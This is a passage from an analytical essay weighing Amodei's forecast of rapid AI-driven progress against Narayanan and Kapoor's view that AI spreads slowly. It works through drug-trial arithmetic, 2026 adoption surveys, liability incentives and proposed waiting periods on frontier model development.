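Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works for days or weeks on its own. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei asks how much adding intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, which he calls "the Singularity", and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. He lists five things that can limit the gain from extra intelligence.

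| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Trials must follow the law, and people are slow to change their habits |
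| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre |

The first two limits make up Kelly's objection to "thinkism". The time people need to understand a result has no row of its own, though Amodei mentions in passing that communicating with people takes time.

He bases his estimate for biology on the observation that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists have known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

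Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are compatible if the main limit is a fixed delay. If every treatment takes five years to develop but a thousand teams can work in parallel, no treatments arrive in the first year, and doctors have to absorb a thousand at once in the fifth.

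Some details of Amodei's forecast are more optimistic than a tenfold speed-up would justify. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take about 148 years.

Amodei says that medical innovations generally reach patients once developed. He presents this as unusual, citing nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back. His forecast for medicine therefore relies on the effective-use assumption, and the record he cites comes from a period when new treatments arrived much more slowly.

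### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them. They also distinguish adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product, from diffusion, the wider spread of its use. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and larger changes come when people adapt to what it makes possible.

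Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a product to everyone in one day, but people need time to change how they work and to learn where the product fails. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and gave workers more autonomy. The gains appeared in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

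Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, and it failed Simon's condition because it overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

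Organisations also have a lot of unwritten knowledge. An AI system cannot learn it by reading, so developers may have to repeat the process of trial and correction in each industry, or even in each firm.

### What they have said since

In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said that start-ups adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months before a large food company does. There, lawyers and security staff must approve the tool, and executives must explain it to the managers below them, who then plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers.

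Amodei's company, Anthropic, has money at stake on the answer because it has to order computing power a year or two before it needs it. At the time of the interview, its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought computing power on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He guessed that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away, but could imagine it taking up to five more years to earn trillions. He therefore bought less computing power than he would have based on his technical forecast alone.

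Patel replied that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models cannot yet do. An AI worker can read a company's files in minutes, and a firm can copy one that it has already vetted. Companies hire people all the time, although people are harder to assess and slower to train. The comparison is fair for jobs done entirely on a computer, but a firm that uses AI workers also has to decide who is responsible when thousands of copies make the same mistake at once.

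In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei still thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. Interest in it surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they cautioned that anyone persuaded by the release might have misunderstood the thesis. It concerns how society adopts AI, so how good a particular model is does little to support or refute it.

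Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper in which Narayanan, Kapoor and others propose that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 90% of invoices right. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, so a manager can send those to a person and stop checking the rest. The other fails at random, so it saves far less human attention because someone has to check every invoice.

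They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction is already close to failing, because the best bots now match a team of professionals on Metaculus, though they have not clearly passed it.

### One drug, from design to prescription

Suppose an AI system designs a drug for a chronic disease. The table shows how many years each stage might take. I invented the durations in the first column to keep the arithmetic simple.

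| Stage | Today | AI only designs the drug | Amodei's faster case | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3 | 0 | 0 | Absorbing information |
| Tests on cells and animals | 2 | 2 | 1 | Biology |
| Trials in patients | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | Biology, then law |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Law, then absorbing information |
| Prescription to most suitable patients | 5 | 5 | 1 | Absorbing information, then law |
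| Total | 17 | 14 | 3 | |

We can tell the causes apart by imagining that everyone could read and understand everything instantly. Design would take almost no time, and doctors would know about the drug on the day of its approval. Regulators would finish reading the application at once, but any waiting period set by law would remain, and the patients in the trial would take just as long to get better.

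If AI speeds up only the design, the whole process becomes about 1.2 times faster, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They think that drug testing has hard limits because of the social harms of experimenting on people, and that societies should not let the number of such experiments grow rapidly.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect that a drug raises survival from 50% to 55%. If the drug raises survival to 80%, about 36 in each group are enough. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects trials and approval for a very effective drug to take about a year.

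However, a smaller trial is not always shorter. Measuring five-year survival takes five years, even with 36 patients. Researchers also learn less about safety from a smaller trial. A side effect that affects one patient in a thousand has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 1,560 patients, but only about a 4% chance among 36.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. If AI raised the success rate from one drug in ten to one in two, companies would need two trials per successful drug instead of ten, but each trial could take as long as before. Trials for chronic diseases also need many patients, and their cost deters investors even when good laboratory models exist, as they do for osteoporosis. Slow trials can also delay drug design, because AI needs data from early human studies to design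 better drugs.

The last stage, prescription, takes up a larger share of the total time as the others get faster. Today it accounts for 5 of the 17 years in the example. If everything else went as fast as Amodei hopes but prescription still took five years, that share would be 5 of 7. Doctors would also have more to learn. If regulators now approve 50 new drugs a year, a tenfold increase would mean almost ten a week. A specialist could ignore most of them, and software could suggest the right one, but in the experiments described earlier, doctors often gained little from an AI adviser that outperformed them.

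### Adoption in 2026

By 2026 AI had spread widely, but most people used it lightly.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, figures reported in December | Businesses that use AI | About 25%, and over 60% in computing and publishing |
| Gallup, third quarter | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter | Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
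| McKinsey, August | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, unchanged |

The Census figures come from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and the others from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. The figures of 25% of businesses and 53% of employees are compatible because the surveys ask different questions of different groups. A large firm employs many people but counts as one business, and some employees may use AI without their employer's knowledge.

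Someone who uses AI a few times a year counts as a user but adds almost nothing to output. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a gain of about 25% during the hours in which people used it. If today's daily users each spend one hour of an eight-hour day with AI and gain the same 25%, the total gain is

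16% × 1/8 × 25% = 0.5%.

A one-off gain of 0.5% would be hard to detect in an economy where productivity grows by about 2.3% a year. Better models would raise the 25% figure, but the total gain also depends on how many hours of work people reorganise around the models.

Profit is a poor measure of the benefit too. A company that cuts costs before its competitors can keep the savings, but once competitors do the same, competition forces prices down and customers get most of the gain. McKinsey's figure could therefore stay flat while AI became more useful.

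These figures fit the slow forecast, but they are little evidence against the fast one. Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect large effects four years after the release of ChatGPT. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years starts when powerful AI arrives, and he said in early 2026 that it had not arrived. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which meets part of his definition, but he also requires AI to do nearly every kind of computer work better than the best people. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, which suggests that some customers can absorb AI quickly, but revenue does not measure how much they benefited.

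### Competition and new firms

Surveys of existing firms could miss change that comes through competition. A company that waits for its managers to understand AI may lose customers to one that has delegated the work to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument, writing that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor.

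New firms can also skip the slowest part of the process. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild around electric motors, but someone who built a factory later could plan for them from the start. Similarly, a new accounting firm could give AI agents most of the work and hire a few people to supervise them, without retraining anybody or replacing old software.

This would still take time. A new firm that started with 1% of a market and doubled its share every year would need six years to reach 64%. That is much faster than electrification, and it doesn't require the older firms to learn anything.

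Company leaders might delegate to AI as well. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and asks how a technology that can do this could be normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that effects that arrive gradually at first need not resemble those of past technologies later. Executives could adopt AI as slowly as factory owners adopted electricity and still end up letting it make decisions, which factory owners never did with electric motors.

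### Liability, regulation and trust

Competition rewards a firm for delegating decisions to AI only if the firm saves more than it has to pay for the AI's mistakes. Suppose an insurer saves $10 per claim by letting AI decide without human review, and this causes one additional serious error in every 10,000 claims. If each error costs the insurer $20,000 in compensation, the expected cost is $2 per claim and delegation is profitable. If each costs $200,000, the expected cost is $20 per claim and the insurer does better to keep its reviewers.

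Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, once competed by neglecting safety because others bore the cost. These races ended when regulation made the companies bear it themselves. Self-driving cars are their modern example. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause these results, although four companies, including Tesla, are too few to rule out differences in money or engineering as the explanation.

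Distrust can also slow adoption where no law applies. Doctors who have received hundreds of false sepsis alarms will probably ignore the next one and may be slow to try a better tool. A good record can build trust faster, as it did for hurricane forecasters, but only where people can soon see whether the AI was right.

These restraints are weaker when harm is slow to appear or hard to trace to one company. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. They worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it, though many AI developers are worried about development races.

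### Proposals to slow development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter argues that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Two days later, it had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

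Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had already shown that it could delay new models. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies and a speed limit on self-improvement. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

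Even a short fixed wait could make a large difference to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after it. The times are 180, 90, 45 days and so on, which add up to 360, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into one year. A 60-day wait after each model would limit the company to six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four, however fast the models became. The wait works like the meeting in the Amdahl's law example, except that people keep this slow step on purpose. The wait does not limit the size of each improvement, so companies might respond by making each generation a bigger advance.

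Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which it says let it move staff to security work.

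Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which might be enough for evaluators to test a model but is short for a legislature. VandeHei and Allen observed that there were still no new laws 11 weeks (77 days) after his first essay.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a limit based on understanding instead of time. They want companies to agree on how far AI is allowed to surpass human intelligence, and to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

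David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. He argued that large AI companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups cannot, and that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. This is a serious objection to audits and resident evaluators, which could cost a small company a large share of its revenue. It is less persuasive against the waiting period, which would mainly delay companies that use one frontier model to build the next.

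Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that they don't, but its length suggests that a company acting alone will not slow down as much as it thinks everyone should. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning.

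If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slowing development would help institutions little, because they already have years between the invention of a method and its widespread use. But AI can also affect people who have not adopted it. In October, operators of PHP websites had to install emergency fixes for flaws that other people had found with AI, whether or not the operators used AI themselves.
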